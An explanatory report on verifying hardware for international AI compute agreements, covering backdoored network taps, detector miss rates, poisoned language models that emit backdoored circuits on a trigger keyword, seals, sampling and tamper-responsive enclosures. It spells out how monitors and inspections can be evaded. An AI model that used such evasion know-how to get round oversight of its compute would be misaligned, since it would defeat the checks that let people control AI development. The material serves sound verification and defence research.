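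The paper treats the other 64 per cent as the detection rate, which is too favourable to the detector. In 27 of the 64 tasks, the last design simply failed to compile or did not work properly. Of the 37 working backdoors, the detector caught 14 and missed 23, a miss rate of 62 per cent. It missed 11 of Claude's 12. (Knechtel and colleagues, who also worked on *TrojanGYM*, give an evasion rate of 83 per cent in their review, but the paper's own results do not support that figure.)

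These were small academic designs, and the attacker had unusually good feedback. A verifier could try to keep its detector secret, or at least stop suppliers from testing designs against it. That would be hard in an agreement between rivals, since the prover will want to know how the verifier reaches an accusation. Evaluators can therefore best use a learned detector to decide which parts of a design experts should read first. If it finds nothing, the evaluator should not lower the estimated risk by much.

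AI tools may also increase the number of possible attackers. Knechtel and colleagues report on a competition in which contestants with minimal hardware expertise used AI agents to insert serious backdoors. This weakens the argument that the verifier might identify most of the people who could design a backdoor because there are so few of them. But the contest does not show that a beginner could get an altered design through a company's review or a factory.

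### When the designer is the attacker

All the microscopy described so far relies on the design being honest. Dorschel and colleagues explicitly exclude dishonest design staff, corrupted design tools and malicious circuit blocks from other suppliers. If a tap's designer made it ignore some traffic, the layout files will include the circuitry that does this, the factory will reproduce it faithfully, and the chip will match the files perfectly under the microscope.

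A verifier who does not trust the designer has to check every step from the idea to the chip. Microscopy can show that the chip matches the layout, which protects against backdoors added at the factory. Someone also has to show that the layout matches the readable source design, which protects against backdoors added through the design tools. Finally, experts from both sides have to read the source and agree that it does what it should and nothing more.

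Baker and colleagues list the middle step, matching a scanned chip to its source design, among the open problems for AI verification. Design tools are also becoming harder to inspect as engineers use language models to write circuits. Knechtel and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model trained on poisoned data produced a backdoored circuit whenever the request contained a certain rare keyword, so an honest engineer could introduce a backdoor by using that keyword.

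Formal verification helps with the last step. Software can prove that a design obeys a stated rule, such as that a tap never sends out its private key, for every possible input, including any trigger. No amount of random testing can do this. But the proof covers only the rules someone thought to write. A proof that the key never leaves through the network port would not rule out a leak through slight variations in power use. Proofs also become harder as designs grow, which is a good reason to keep verification devices simple.

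### How Crypto AG's machines came to light

The best-known case of a dishonest designer is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it in 1970. They had the company sell many customers machines with ciphers that the agencies could break. The BND left the partnership in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018.

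Comparing a Crypto AG machine with the company's drawings would not have revealed the weakness, because it was part of the design. A customer would have needed cryptographers able to find a flaw that other experts had carefully hidden. Some Crypto AG engineers noticed that the ciphers were weaker than they needed to be, but most employees didn't know who owned the company.

Suspicion grew for other reasons. In 1986, President Reagan publicly cited intercepted Libyan messages after the bombing of a Berlin nightclub. In 1992, Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman, and held him for nine months. After his release he spoke publicly about his doubts, and in 1995 the Baltimore Sun reported that American intelligence had rigged the machines. The company denied the accusations, and many governments kept buying from it. Detailed proof came only in February 2020, when the Washington Post and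 the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported on the agencies' internal histories.

So people and documents, rather than an examination of the hardware, exposed the operation. Some governments may have found the flaw and kept quiet, since a country that knows its line is insecure can use it to mislead the listener. Even so, the public record gives little reason to expect a backdoor to come to light quickly. This one took 50 years to confirm, while a forbidden training run could be over in months.

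The Soviet Union and China avoided the problem by never buying from Crypto AG. Rival states in an AI agreement are likely to be just as wary of a single foreign supplier. The invented data centre gets all its taps from one company. When one company supplies all the taps, the evaluator should find out who owns and controls it as well as examining its products.

### The unproven Supermicro reports

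The Bloomberg story about Supermicro, an American server maker, is a much weaker case. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese agents had tiny spying chips added to the company's circuit boards, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt the companies' statements, and an outside firm that Supermicro hired found no malicious hardware on the boards it tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, which Supermicro also rejected.

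The denials alone prove little, because Crypto AG also denied accusations that turned out to be true. It matters more that nobody has publicly produced an altered board. An extra chip is among the easiest alterations to demonstrate, since anyone with such a board could photograph it, X-ray it and let independent laboratories examine it. If these boards had reached dozens of companies, many people would have had the chance to keep one. Secrecy might partly explain why none has appeared, but this explanation becomes less convincing as the years pass.

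An evaluator should therefore treat the story as unproven and not use it to estimate how often such attacks happen. Board-level tampering is still technically plausible and relatively cheap to look for. Inspectors can compare X-rays of the delivered boards with the assembly drawings and identify any part that doesn't belong, without needing to see individual transistors.

### Firmware that misreports itself

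A device with flawless circuits can still give false readings if its firmware is malicious. Querying the device for its firmware's fingerprint does not reliably reveal this, because malicious firmware can return the fingerprint of the legitimate version.

In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed how a backdoor can survive an inspection of the source code. He described a compiler, the program that translates readable source code into machine instructions, that added a backdoor whenever it compiled a computer's login program. When it compiled its own source code, it added the same malicious behaviour to the new copy of itself. Thompson could then remove the malicious lines from the compiler's source code. Anyone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong, but recompiling them would put the backdoor back.

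Attestation is meant to prevent firmware from measuring itself, because a small, permanent program in the chip measures the firmware before it starts. The verifier must trust that program, the signing key and the circuits they depend on, all of which come from the chip's designer and factory. The evaluator should ask which component makes each measurement and whether the firmware can change the result. This matters for proposals to count an AI chip's operations with its existing performance counters. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against someone determined to cheat, because engineers designed them for debugging and firmware can access them.

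A verifier can also switch the device off, read its memory chip with separate equipment, and compare the contents with a copy that both sides have built from agreed source code. This avoids relying on what the device reports about itself. The verifier can partly address the problem of Thompson's compiler by building the suspect compiler from its source code with an unrelated compiler, using the result to build the same source code again, and checking whether the final copy is identical to the suspect compiler. Any difference needs an explanation. These checks can miss code in a part of the memory that the equipment cannot read, or a memory chip that sends clean contents to the inspector's equipment and different contents to the processor.

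### Arms control's search for electronics both sides can trust

Nuclear inspectors have faced almost the same problem for decades. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but the radiation they measure can reveal how the warhead works. The usual proposal is an *information barrier*, a machine that takes the secret measurement and shows only a harmless answer, such as a green or red light. The warhead's owner must be sure that the machine reveals nothing else, and the inspector must be sure that the light shows the true result. An analysis cluster that examines a rival's AI training and reports only pass or fail has to satisfy both sides in the same way.

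In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), the arms control researcher Alexander Glaser says that if one party owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

Letting the other party build the machine only reverses the problem. Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, developed a "trusted processor" for this purpose. Its Russian counterpart, VNIITF, evaluated the processor and then began developing its own (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007).

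New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, avoided most of the difficulty by relying little on electronics. Inspectors used simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. They checked the counters mostly by testing whether they responded to a known radioactive source. This functional test would not detect a hidden trigger in a counter.

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) write that almost thirty years of research had produced no viable and widely accepted information barrier. Several teams built prototypes, but they struggled to show that the machines had no hidden switches or secret ways of sending out data. There is still no accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. If a supplier's documents claim that a system has none, an evaluator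 should ask which kinds of alteration the supplier looked for and how.

Kütt and Glaser's solution was to use very old hardware. Their prototype runs on the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that powered early home computers. It has about 4,200 transistors, and its 8-micron features are nearly 300 times as wide as those on a 28-nanometre chip, which makes it far easier to inspect. Its designers also did not know it would be used to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to plant a backdoor for that purpose. Someone could still put a modern circuit in a vintage case, so the parties need to confirm that the chips are old, which they can do by opening a random sample.

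The H100 has about 19 million times as many transistors as the 6502, and this gap limits what vintage electronics can do for AI verification. An early 6502 handled eight bits at a time and ran at about one million cycles per second, so it could read at most about 8 million bits per second. A single fast data-centre link can carry 400 billion. A tap on that link would need 50,000 of these processors just to read the traffic.

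A very simple processor could still be useful at the end of the process, where it could compare the verdicts of two analysis machines, one built by each side, and release a "pass" only if they agree. Somewhat larger circuits may also be small enough to examine thoroughly. Ansari describes a proposed security block for AI chips that would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, roughly ten times as many as the 6502. But the block would be part of a huge modern chip with much finer features, so it would be harder to check than an older, standalone chip with the same number of transistors.

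Another approach is to avoid digital logic wherever possible. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, made a passive sensor that does not depend on trusted electronics or secret keys. *Passive high explosive neutron inspection (PHENIX)* describes an information barrier that uses analog equipment. The nearest equivalent in a data centre is an optical splitter, a piece of glass that sends part of the light in a cable down a second path. Both sides can inspect it and confirm that it contains no circuits. But turning the light into data requires a complex digital chip, so the splitter guarantees only that the tap receives the traffic, not that it reports the traffic correctly.

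Arms control specialists also treat equipment as belonging to whichever side last had sole control of it, even if that side bought it from an ordinary shop. By that rule, a tap that has passed every examination counts as the prover's if it then spends a night in the prover's storeroom.

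## Choosing how many devices to inspect and guarding them afterwards

The most thorough examinations destroy the device, so the verifier can use them on only a sample of the 10,000 taps in the invented data centre, and then has to make sure that nobody alters the rest. The required sample size depends mainly on how many altered taps the attacker needs.

### The size of the sample

Suppose that *D* of *N* devices are altered and the verifier draws *n* of them at random. The first device is clean with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*. If it is, *N* − 1 devices remain, of which *N* − *D* − 1 are clean, and so on. The chance that the sample contains at least one altered device is therefore

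P = 1 − [(*N* − *D*)/*N*] × [(*N* − *D* − 1)/(*N* − 1)] × … × [(*N* − *D* − *n* + 1)/(*N* − *n* + 1)].

The table shows how many of the 10,000 taps the verifier must examine for a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. The last column assumes that the laboratory misses 20 per cent of the altered taps it examines.

| Altered taps | Sample if the laboratory misses none | Sample if it misses 20% |
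| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 29 | 36 |
| 100 | 294 | About 370 |
| 10 | About 2,590 | About 3,200 |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% is out of reach |

The values in the last column are close to 1 − (1 − *sn*/*N*)ᴰ, where *s* is the chance that the laboratory recognises an altered tap. If only one tap is altered and *s* = 0.8, even destroying all 10,000 taps would give only an 80 per cent chance of finding it.

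These figures assume that misses are independent, as they might be if specks of dust caused them. But an attacker would probably make the same change to every tap. If the microscope cannot show that change, such as a swap between look-alike cells, the laboratory will miss it every time. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the microscope cannot show the change, the chance of detection is at most 80 per cent, however large the sample is. Using a second method on part of the sample would then help more than examining more taps with the first.

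Before accepting a sample size, the evaluator should ask how many altered taps a worthwhile violation would need. If hiding a large training run takes 1,000 altered taps, a sample of a few dozen is a serious obstacle. If it takes only ten, the verifier has to destroy about a quarter of the taps. Sampling doesn't work for something unique, such as the analysis cluster, so the verifier has to examine it in full, or duplicate it and compare the results.

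Sampling works much better for records than for hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps that record a fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that the verifier can later demand the original data behind any fingerprint. If the prover has misreported 0.1 per cent of the records, 3,200 random demands have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. That chance is practically the same for a million records or a trillion, and checking them destroys nothing.

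That calculation uses a shortcut, 1 − (1 − *D*/*N*)ⁿ, which ignores that each draw leaves fewer devices in the pool. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, uses the same formula and gives 300 checks for a 1 per cent flaw rate, close to the exact figure of 294 for the taps. But with ten altered taps in 10,000, the shortcut gives 2,995 instead of about 2,590, so it would waste roughly 400 taps.

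### Drawing the sample jointly

Nuclear arms control has a well-developed proposal for sampling equipment that each side wants to be the last to examine in private. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, written at the US weapons laboratory Los Alamos, suggest this sequence:

1. Both sides develop the equipment together.
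2. The prover checks several identical copies.
3. The verifier picks one copy at random for use and at least one other to take away. The remaining copies become spares under a joint seal.
4. The verifier examines the copy it took, and may take it apart.
5. Both sides test the copy that will be used.
6. They use it for the inspection.

This gives some protection even to the analysis cluster, provided that the two sides can afford several copies. Say they build five, put one to use and take two apart. A prover that alters one copy has a 20 per cent chance that the draw puts it into use and a 40 per cent chance that it ends up in the laboratory. Altering two copies leaves the chance of success at 20 per cent but raises the chance of discovery to 70 per cent. Altering all five guarantees discovery. (All this assumes a fair draw and a laboratory that misses nothing.)

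The spares are a weak point. If one of the five copies has been altered, there is a 40 per cent chance that it goes into storage, and it could enter service years later when something breaks. It would be safer to draw again each time a spare is needed and take another copy apart then.

MacArthur and his co-authors set aside the case that matters most here, in which one side is not committed to the agreement. The random draw does not depend on good faith, because a prover that alters the copies still cannot know which one will go to the laboratory. Joint development is more vulnerable, because a prover that helps write the design could put the same weakness in every copy.

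*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, an earlier Los Alamos paper by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, is more cautious about the whole method. It argues that random selection changes the problem without solving it. The difficult examination moves to the verifier's own laboratory, where there is plenty of time, but the result is evidence about the copy in use only if both copies stay unchanged after the draw. The verifier therefore has to guard one copy on its way to the laboratory and the other inside the prover's building. Small modules make this easier because they are cheaper to duplicate and transport, although very small ones are easier to lose track of.

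For the taps, the draw should happen after delivery, so it also covers anything that happened in transit. One fair method is for each side to choose a secret number from 0 to 9,999 and submit a sealed copy before either side reveals its number. They then add the two numbers, subtracting 10,000 if the total is 10,000 or more. If the prover chose 6,214 and the verifier 8,901, they would take tap 5,115. As long as one side chose at random, the other could not steer the result. A side that refuses to open its number after seeing the other's should be treated as failing the inspection, because otherwise it could keep refusing until it liked the outcome.

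### The price of taking devices apart

The cost of inspection includes the destroyed devices, the laboratory work and the delay. At $30,000 each, destroying 370 H100s would cost about $11 million, excluding laboratory work. Taps should be much cheaper, but examining one in the laboratory may cost more than the tap itself. If replacing and examining each tap cost $50,000 (an invented figure), a sample of 36 would cost $1.8 million, 370 would cost $18.5 million and 3,200 would cost $160 million.

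Time may be the tighter limit. If one laboratory needs a week per tap, 370 taps would take it about seven years. Twenty laboratories working in parallel could finish in a little over four months, which might still be too late to stop a training run.

Baker and colleagues suggest speeding up the work by using several copies of a chip and grinding each down to a different layer. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so one complete picture could use up 100 chips. This method is good at finding a change the factory made to every chip but poor at finding a change to only some of them, because the laboratory sees just one layer of each. If 100 chips out of 10,000 are altered in a single layer, each has only a 1 in 100 chance, when inspected, of being examined at that layer. Even destroying all 10,000 would leave a 37 per cent chance of missing every altered chip. An evaluator who reads that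 a laboratory "examined 300 chips" should ask how much of each chip it looked at.

Los Alamos had no firm estimate for the nuclear case either. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practicalities are not well understood.

### A coerced selector or technician

The arithmetic above depends on the draw being random. If one official draws the sample and a blackmailer tells them which taps to avoid, the chance of detection falls to zero, whether the sample is 29 taps or 2,590. Leaking the list early also undermines the inspection, because someone can swap the chosen taps for clean ones before the inspectors collect them. The joint draw largely removes the first danger. To reduce the second, inspectors should collect the taps immediately after the draw, while both sides watch.

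A coerced technician is harder to detect because the sample is genuine and only the result is false. The verifier can check the laboratory by adding a few taps with known, harmless changes, without telling the staff which they are. A laboratory that finds 80 per cent of altered taps would miss all five planted ones only about once in 3,000 times, so a report of no changes would be very suspicious. This check catches a technician who passes everything, but not one who reports the planted taps honestly and ignores only the kind of change the blackmailer described. Catching the second kind of technician requires another laboratory, in a different country, to keep the original images and reanalyse some of them.

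### Interception, repairs and spares

Equipment can change hands many times between the factory and the rack. In May 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published a 2010 internal document from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that described how the agency intercepted routers and servers American companies were shipping to customers abroad, installed surveillance tools, repackaged the equipment and sent it on. The manufacturer did not need to cooperate or even know, and an inspection at the factory would have missed the tools because they were installed later.

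This is stronger evidence than the disputed Supermicro reports because it comes from the agency's own account. It shows that a state can tamper with deliveries to chosen customers, but not how many altered devices an agency could slip into a single order of 10,000 taps. Each intercepted crate would add to the delay and involve more people. A single order for the analysis cluster would be a much easier target.

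The defence is an unbroken chain of custody, the record of who held each device from manufacture to disposal. For the AI chips themselves, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier check the location and owner of a random sample throughout the chips' lives, using inspections and perhaps cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. The sampling formula works well here because checking a chip doesn't destroy it. If a contractor has secretly sold 5,000 of a prover's 100,000 declared chips, inspectors who ask to see 59 randomly chosen chips by serial number have a 95 per cent chance of asking for at least one of the missing chips.

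In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider this kind of low-technology check available immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and set up cameras to make sure the declared chips stay there. The main obstacle is political, because the prover has to let the inspectors in.

Repairs repeatedly break the chain of custody. If the site replaces 200 taps a year, each year's batch needs its own sample, and the smaller the batch, the larger the share that must be inspected. If 20 of the 200 are altered, the verifier must take apart 27, or 13.5 per cent of the batch, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an altered one. With the same tenth altered, the original 10,000 taps needed a sample of less than 0.3 per cent. It would be cheaper to buy five years' worth of spares at the start, include them when drawing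 the first sample and lock the rest away under joint seal. The storeroom would then need to be as well protected as the data hall.

### What seals, cameras and device fingerprints can show

A seal is meant to reveal a break-in afterwards, not prevent it, so it works only if anyone who opens and restores it, or replaces it, leaves a trace that an inspector will notice. Starting in the 1990s, a team at Los Alamos assessed well over a hundred types of seal, including electronic ones, and reported that one practised person with ordinary tools could defeat most of them within minutes.

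Those tests took place in a laboratory, without guards or cameras, so they don't give the failure rate of a seal in a guarded building. But a state attacker can also practise on copies, and the results are bad enough that an evaluator should not rely on the manufacturer's claims about a seal. In the tests, inspectors who knew what a tampered seal was likely to look like were better at spotting tampering than those who only checked that the seal was there and the number matched.

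Even a poor seal can help against an attack that needs many devices. Suppose inspectors notice only 5 per cent of the tampered seals they check, and 100 of 10,000 seals have been tampered with. If they check all 10,000, they have a 99 per cent chance of noticing at least one of the 100. If they check a random 294, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. If only one device has been altered, the chance is at most 5 per cent, even if they check every seal. These figures are invented and again assume that misses are independent, but a method of tampering that leaves no visible trace would defeat every seal of that type.

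Unlike a seal, a camera can record who approached a device, but this helps only if the camera is working and somebody reviews the recordings. A camera that works 99 per cent of the time records nothing for about 88 hours a year. The evaluator should find out whether those hours are random or coincide with maintenance visits, and whether the prover controls the power supply.

A *physically unclonable function* (PUF) identifies a device by tiny accidental differences in its manufacture, which even the factory should be unable to copy. This helps inspectors notice if someone has swapped one tap for another. It is much less useful if someone has altered the original tap without disturbing the part that provides the identity. Researchers have found ways to imitate some published designs, so "unclonable" describes an aim rather than a tested property.

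*Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020) warns that arms control already has some security theatre, meaning measures that look protective but achieve little. It treats this as a matter of degree, since hardly any measure is completely useless. Seals deserve particular suspicion because they are visible, cheap and easy to count. A report that all 10,000 seals were intact is weak evidence unless it also covers how well the inspectors can recognise a tampered one.

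### FlexHEG and tamper-responsive enclosures

A more ambitious approach is to build the response to tampering into the device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called FlexHEG, which puts each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second, open-source processor that checks how the chip is used. If sensors detect tampering, the enclosure erases the secret keys so that nobody can use them to sign false statements, and it can also disable the chip permanently. The detection system would be separate from the second processor and have no remote trigger, which partly addresses the prover's fear that a rival could destroy its chips from a distance.

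Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that verification needs only tamper-evident enclosures, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Such enclosures can deter a covert adversary, which will cheat only if it expects to remain undetected. A state that no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosures open and use the chips, so enforcing a promise about future use requires chips that stop working when someone tampers with them.

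False alarms make the stronger version costly. If 100,000 enclosed chips each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year of disabling themselves by mistake, the owner would lose 100 chips a year, worth $3 million at $30,000 each. Regular accidental failures would also let a cheat pass off deliberate ones as accidents.

FlexHEG would ideally be built into new chips, but that takes years. Petrie and Aarne consider adding it to existing chips as a faster option. They note that an added device may need extra supply-chain security and may be easier for an attacker to separate from the chip it is supposed to monitor.

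An enclosure also does not protect against an authorised software update. FlexHEG devices would accept an update only if enough of the agreed parties had approved it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a device could be required to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or stop its chip from operating. This would keep security fixes up to date, but updates every three months would give coerced keyholders 40 chances in ten years to approve a malicious one. Inspectors should read the memory of a fresh random sample of devices after each update. They can return those devices to service afterwards, so a sample of several hundred is practical.

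### The return to guards

The retrofit designs of 2026 rely much less on enclosures. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks a device's own defences are unlikely to be enough to rule out tampering by a highly capable adversary any time soon. He therefore makes physical security a prerequisite and uses seals and PUFs only as additional layers.

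Cankaya's system would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, the cables of the taps and sensors, and everyone who enters the data centre, along with the devices they touch. Inspectors would check seals, sensors and the simple optical parts only occasionally, at random. The optical parts should be easy to swap, so that inspectors can send one to a laboratory at short notice. Even after an inspection, each side would still distrust any complex chip it had not made itself.

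His taps would also have logic that can't be reprogrammed. This prevents malicious updates, but repairing a design flaw could require replacing thousands of taps by hand, which would give repair staff the access that software keyholders no longer have.

Neither retrofit paper shows that the guarding would work. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring of the site forces all traffic through the monitored gateway, but they leave that physical monitoring out of their design's scope. Cankaya's overview, which is explicitly a working draft, leaves secure installation for later and does not settle how to power the taps safely. An evaluator who receives such a design should therefore treat the guarding plan as missing and ask for it.

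Guards also bring back the risk of coercion. Staffing one post day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time employees. Four posts with one guard from each side at all times would need about 40 guards, any of whom could be threatened at home or through their family. Cankaya suggests mixed teams for guards as well as inspectors.

Guarding will have some gaps even if the guards are honest. Suppose that a power failure blinds the cameras for an hour in a hall with 500 taps, and that an intruder could have altered 20 of them in that time. The verifier could treat the hall as unexamined and take 69 taps apart for a 95 per cent chance of finding a change. It might reasonably decide that 20 taps are too few to hide anything important, and skip the inspection to save money. But 50 such gaps would give intruders time to alter the 1,000 taps that a large hidden job might need, so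 the evaluator should ask for the total number of taps exposed in this way over the whole life of the agreement.

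## Checking that no single person or supplier can defeat every safeguard

A gap in one safeguard matters less if another would still catch the cheat, so designers often say their scheme has several independent layers. The evaluator has to check whether that is true. A *common cause* is one event, person or supplier that makes several safeguards fail together. Safeguards can share a common cause even if each looks sound on its own.

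### The dependency grid

The evaluator can look for common causes with a grid that has a row for each safeguard and a column for each person, supplier, key and building in the trust inventory. The evaluator marks a cell "yes" if that person, supplier, key or building, when corrupt or compromised, could make the safeguard miss a violation without anyone noticing. Failures that set off an alarm don't count, as long as an honest person would investigate them. A column with a "yes" in most of its rows is a common cause.

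Suppose the invented data centre also has power meters, made by a different company from the taps, and its owner claims to have five independent safeguards. One official has the authority to close alarms from the taps, the meters and the re-run work. The table shows the most important columns.

| Safeguard | Official who closes alarms | Software keyholders | Tap company | Analysis cluster | Site guards |
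| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network taps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power meters | Yes | Yes, through the cluster | Yes, through one part | Yes | Yes |
| Recomputation | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the tap records | Yes | Yes |
| Inspections | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower line | No | No | No | No | No |

The tap company appears in the power meters' row because it supplies the meter company with the part that transmits the meters' readings. A backdoor in that part could falsify the readings. An evaluator who looked only at direct suppliers would have missed this.

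Covering one column at a time shows what would still catch a cheat. If someone blackmails the official, nobody will act on what the taps, meters and cluster detect, even if they all work perfectly. Those three therefore count as one safeguard. Only the inspections and the whistleblower line remain, so the scheme has at most three independent safeguards, or one if the attacker also controls the guards.

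The evaluator should also add a column for each government with power over the staff. If the official, the keyholders and the guards all live in the prover's country, its government can give orders to all of them. Anything else that several entries share, such as a parent company, a power supply or an office that resets passwords, should have its own column too.

Common causes weaken layered safeguards just as they weaken a pair of keyholders. If five protections each failed 1 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all five would fail once in ten billion cases. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same figure to explain why very high safety usually takes several layers. But if an event that defeats all five also has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening, the overall risk is about 0.1 per cent, ten million times higher.

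In the invented data centre, suppose that the taps, meters and recomputation each miss a violation 10 per cent of the time, independently, and that there is a 2 per cent chance that an attacker controls the official. (These inputs are invented, like the others in this section unless a source is named.) The chance that all three fail is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ ≈ 2.1 per cent.

Better taps that miss only 1 per cent of violations would reduce the risk to 2.0 per cent. Giving each safeguard its own official would be far more effective. If an attacker has an independent 2 per cent chance of controlling each official, the risk falls to about 0.16 per cent. The three officials should not share an employer or a home town, for the same reasons as the two keyholders.

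### Adding a second supplier

Adding a second tap company helps only if every cable has a tap from each company, so that a backdoor in one tap will make its records disagree with the other's. If each company supplies the taps for half the cables, either one can hide traffic on half the site, and the attacker has two companies to try instead of one. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar comparison for the verifier's own computers, noting that it reveals backdoors whose activation isn't coordinated across suppliers.

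This would take 20,000 taps instead of 10,000. It would be cheaper to fit second taps to a few dozen randomly chosen cables and move those taps regularly. If 1,000 taps are altered, 29 random cables are enough, as in the sampling table. But the attacker must not know which cables have a second tap, or it could keep the hidden job away from them.

Safeguards that measure different things are also less likely to fail together. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, recommends using different physical quantities, technologies, signal paths and power sources where possible. Taps and power meters measure different quantities, data and electricity, but in the invented data centre both signals go to the same cluster and the same official.

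### How much power meters depend on recomputation

One safeguard may also need another to work well. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examined how much hidden work a power meter could miss if the prover was trying to fool it. The energy a calculation uses depends on the chip's voltage, the data and the number format, all of which the prover controls. A cheating prover can run the declared job efficiently and use the energy it saves for hidden work, so the total looks like that of an honest but wasteful run.

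The researchers expressed the largest amount of hidden work as a fraction, *β*, of what the machine could do in the whole period using the declared number format. From measurements on NVIDIA A100 chips, they calculated a worst case of 1.16. The fraction can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a simpler format that runs twice as fast. This upper limit combines several worst cases that might not all occur together. However, the researchers also found that a schedule designed to keep the energy total unchanged could hide a fraction of at least 0.41. Over 30 days, that is about 12 days' work at full capacity, more than the ten missing days in the bookkeeping example at the start.

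Under the strictest conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, including the right to re-run the declared work at the same operating settings, *β* fell to 0.059, or less than two days in 30. The meters are therefore a strong safeguard only if the recomputation can be trusted. An attacker who corrupts the analysis cluster defeats the recomputation and makes the meters much less useful without touching them. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that nobody can forge the meters' readings and that the declared work took place.

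Dependence between safeguards can also help. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblowers and interviews make tampering with chips riskier, because the people involved might talk. An evaluator can count this deterrence as a benefit of the whistleblower line, but should not then treat the low chance of tampering as separate evidence that the scheme is safe. Someone who corrupts the line removes both its reports and its deterrent effect.

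### Designs without a mutually trusted chip

The analysis cluster and tap company are common causes partly because both sides have to rely on the same equipment. Decades of arms control research failed to produce complex electronics that both sides trust, so some newer designs try to do without them. In these designs, each side uses its own processors, and both sides can inspect the simple optical parts that determine what each processor receives.

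The taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose for a data centre's outside connections apply this idea. They form part of a gateway, which works as follows:

1. Everything that enters or leaves the data centre by cable passes through the gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites technical fields in which the prover could hide information. Both sides contribute to any random values it needs, much as in the joint draw for choosing taps. It also releases the data on a fixed schedule, so that the timing reveals little.
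3. The verifier's processor calculates a *hash* of each batch of data, a short fingerprint that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the batch. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the prover keeps the data.
4. An optical splitter gives the prover a copy of the outgoing hashes. The prover calculates the same hashes itself and checks that nothing else is leaving.
5. The prover's device adjusts the timing of the hashes, in case the verifier's processor has hidden a signal in it. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the device has not changed the hashes.
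6. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The prover must send the original data to a secured cluster, which re-runs the work and checks that it produces the same hashes.

The hashes commit the prover to one version of every record before anyone chooses the audit sample. This order matters because a prover that knew in advance which jobs the verifier would audit could make honest records for those jobs and false ones for the rest.

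Hashes can also reveal secrets if each covers too little data. The verifier could hash millions of likely phrases and look for matches. Cankaya and colleagues therefore suggest that each batch contain at least ten tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces.

The secured cluster can follow the same principle. A one-way optical link can carry the verifier's audit requests into the cluster but cannot carry anything back. Each side's processors then run the same check, and the cluster issues a "pass" only if they agree. If the check needs a powerful AI chip that the verifier does not trust, the verifier can give that chip the inputs but withhold the prover's declared answer. A simple device that the verifier does trust then compares the chip's answer with the prover's, so a backdoored chip cannot just repeat the expected one.

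### What comparing outputs can miss

The prover's processor and the verifier's processor together provide only one safeguard against a false "pass", because a cheating prover can control what its own processor outputs. An attacker who corrupts the verifier's processor, or coerces its administrator, can then make both processors give the same false result. The verifier should therefore have at least two processors of its own, from different suppliers and with different administrators. The prover's processor is still useful for protecting the prover's secrets.

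Two processors can also be wrong in the same way without any attack. In 1986, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported that programmers who worked separately on the same specification had made overlapping mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus recently repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 AI models and three programming languages. Many of the programs still failed together.

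If both of the verifier's teams use the same AI model to write their software, the grid needs a column for that model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that the errors of different models become more alike as the models improve, so using two different models may not be enough. The evaluator could ask each team to write its own tests and run them on the other's software. These tests would not catch mistakes in the shared specification, so someone who wrote neither program should also review it.

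### Guards, installers and hidden channels

The gateway reduces dependence on chip suppliers but increases dependence on guards and installers. If installers leave one cable outside the gateway, or guards let someone add one later, the prover can send results around the gateway and every hash will still be correct. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, and they call for specialists in cybersecurity and physical security to attack it.

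Even a perfect gateway checks only what goes in and out. A forbidden model could do research inside the data centre and send out only short conclusions. Cankaya and colleagues recommend extra checks on the work itself, such as taps between the chips. The invented data centre would therefore still need its 10,000 internal taps.

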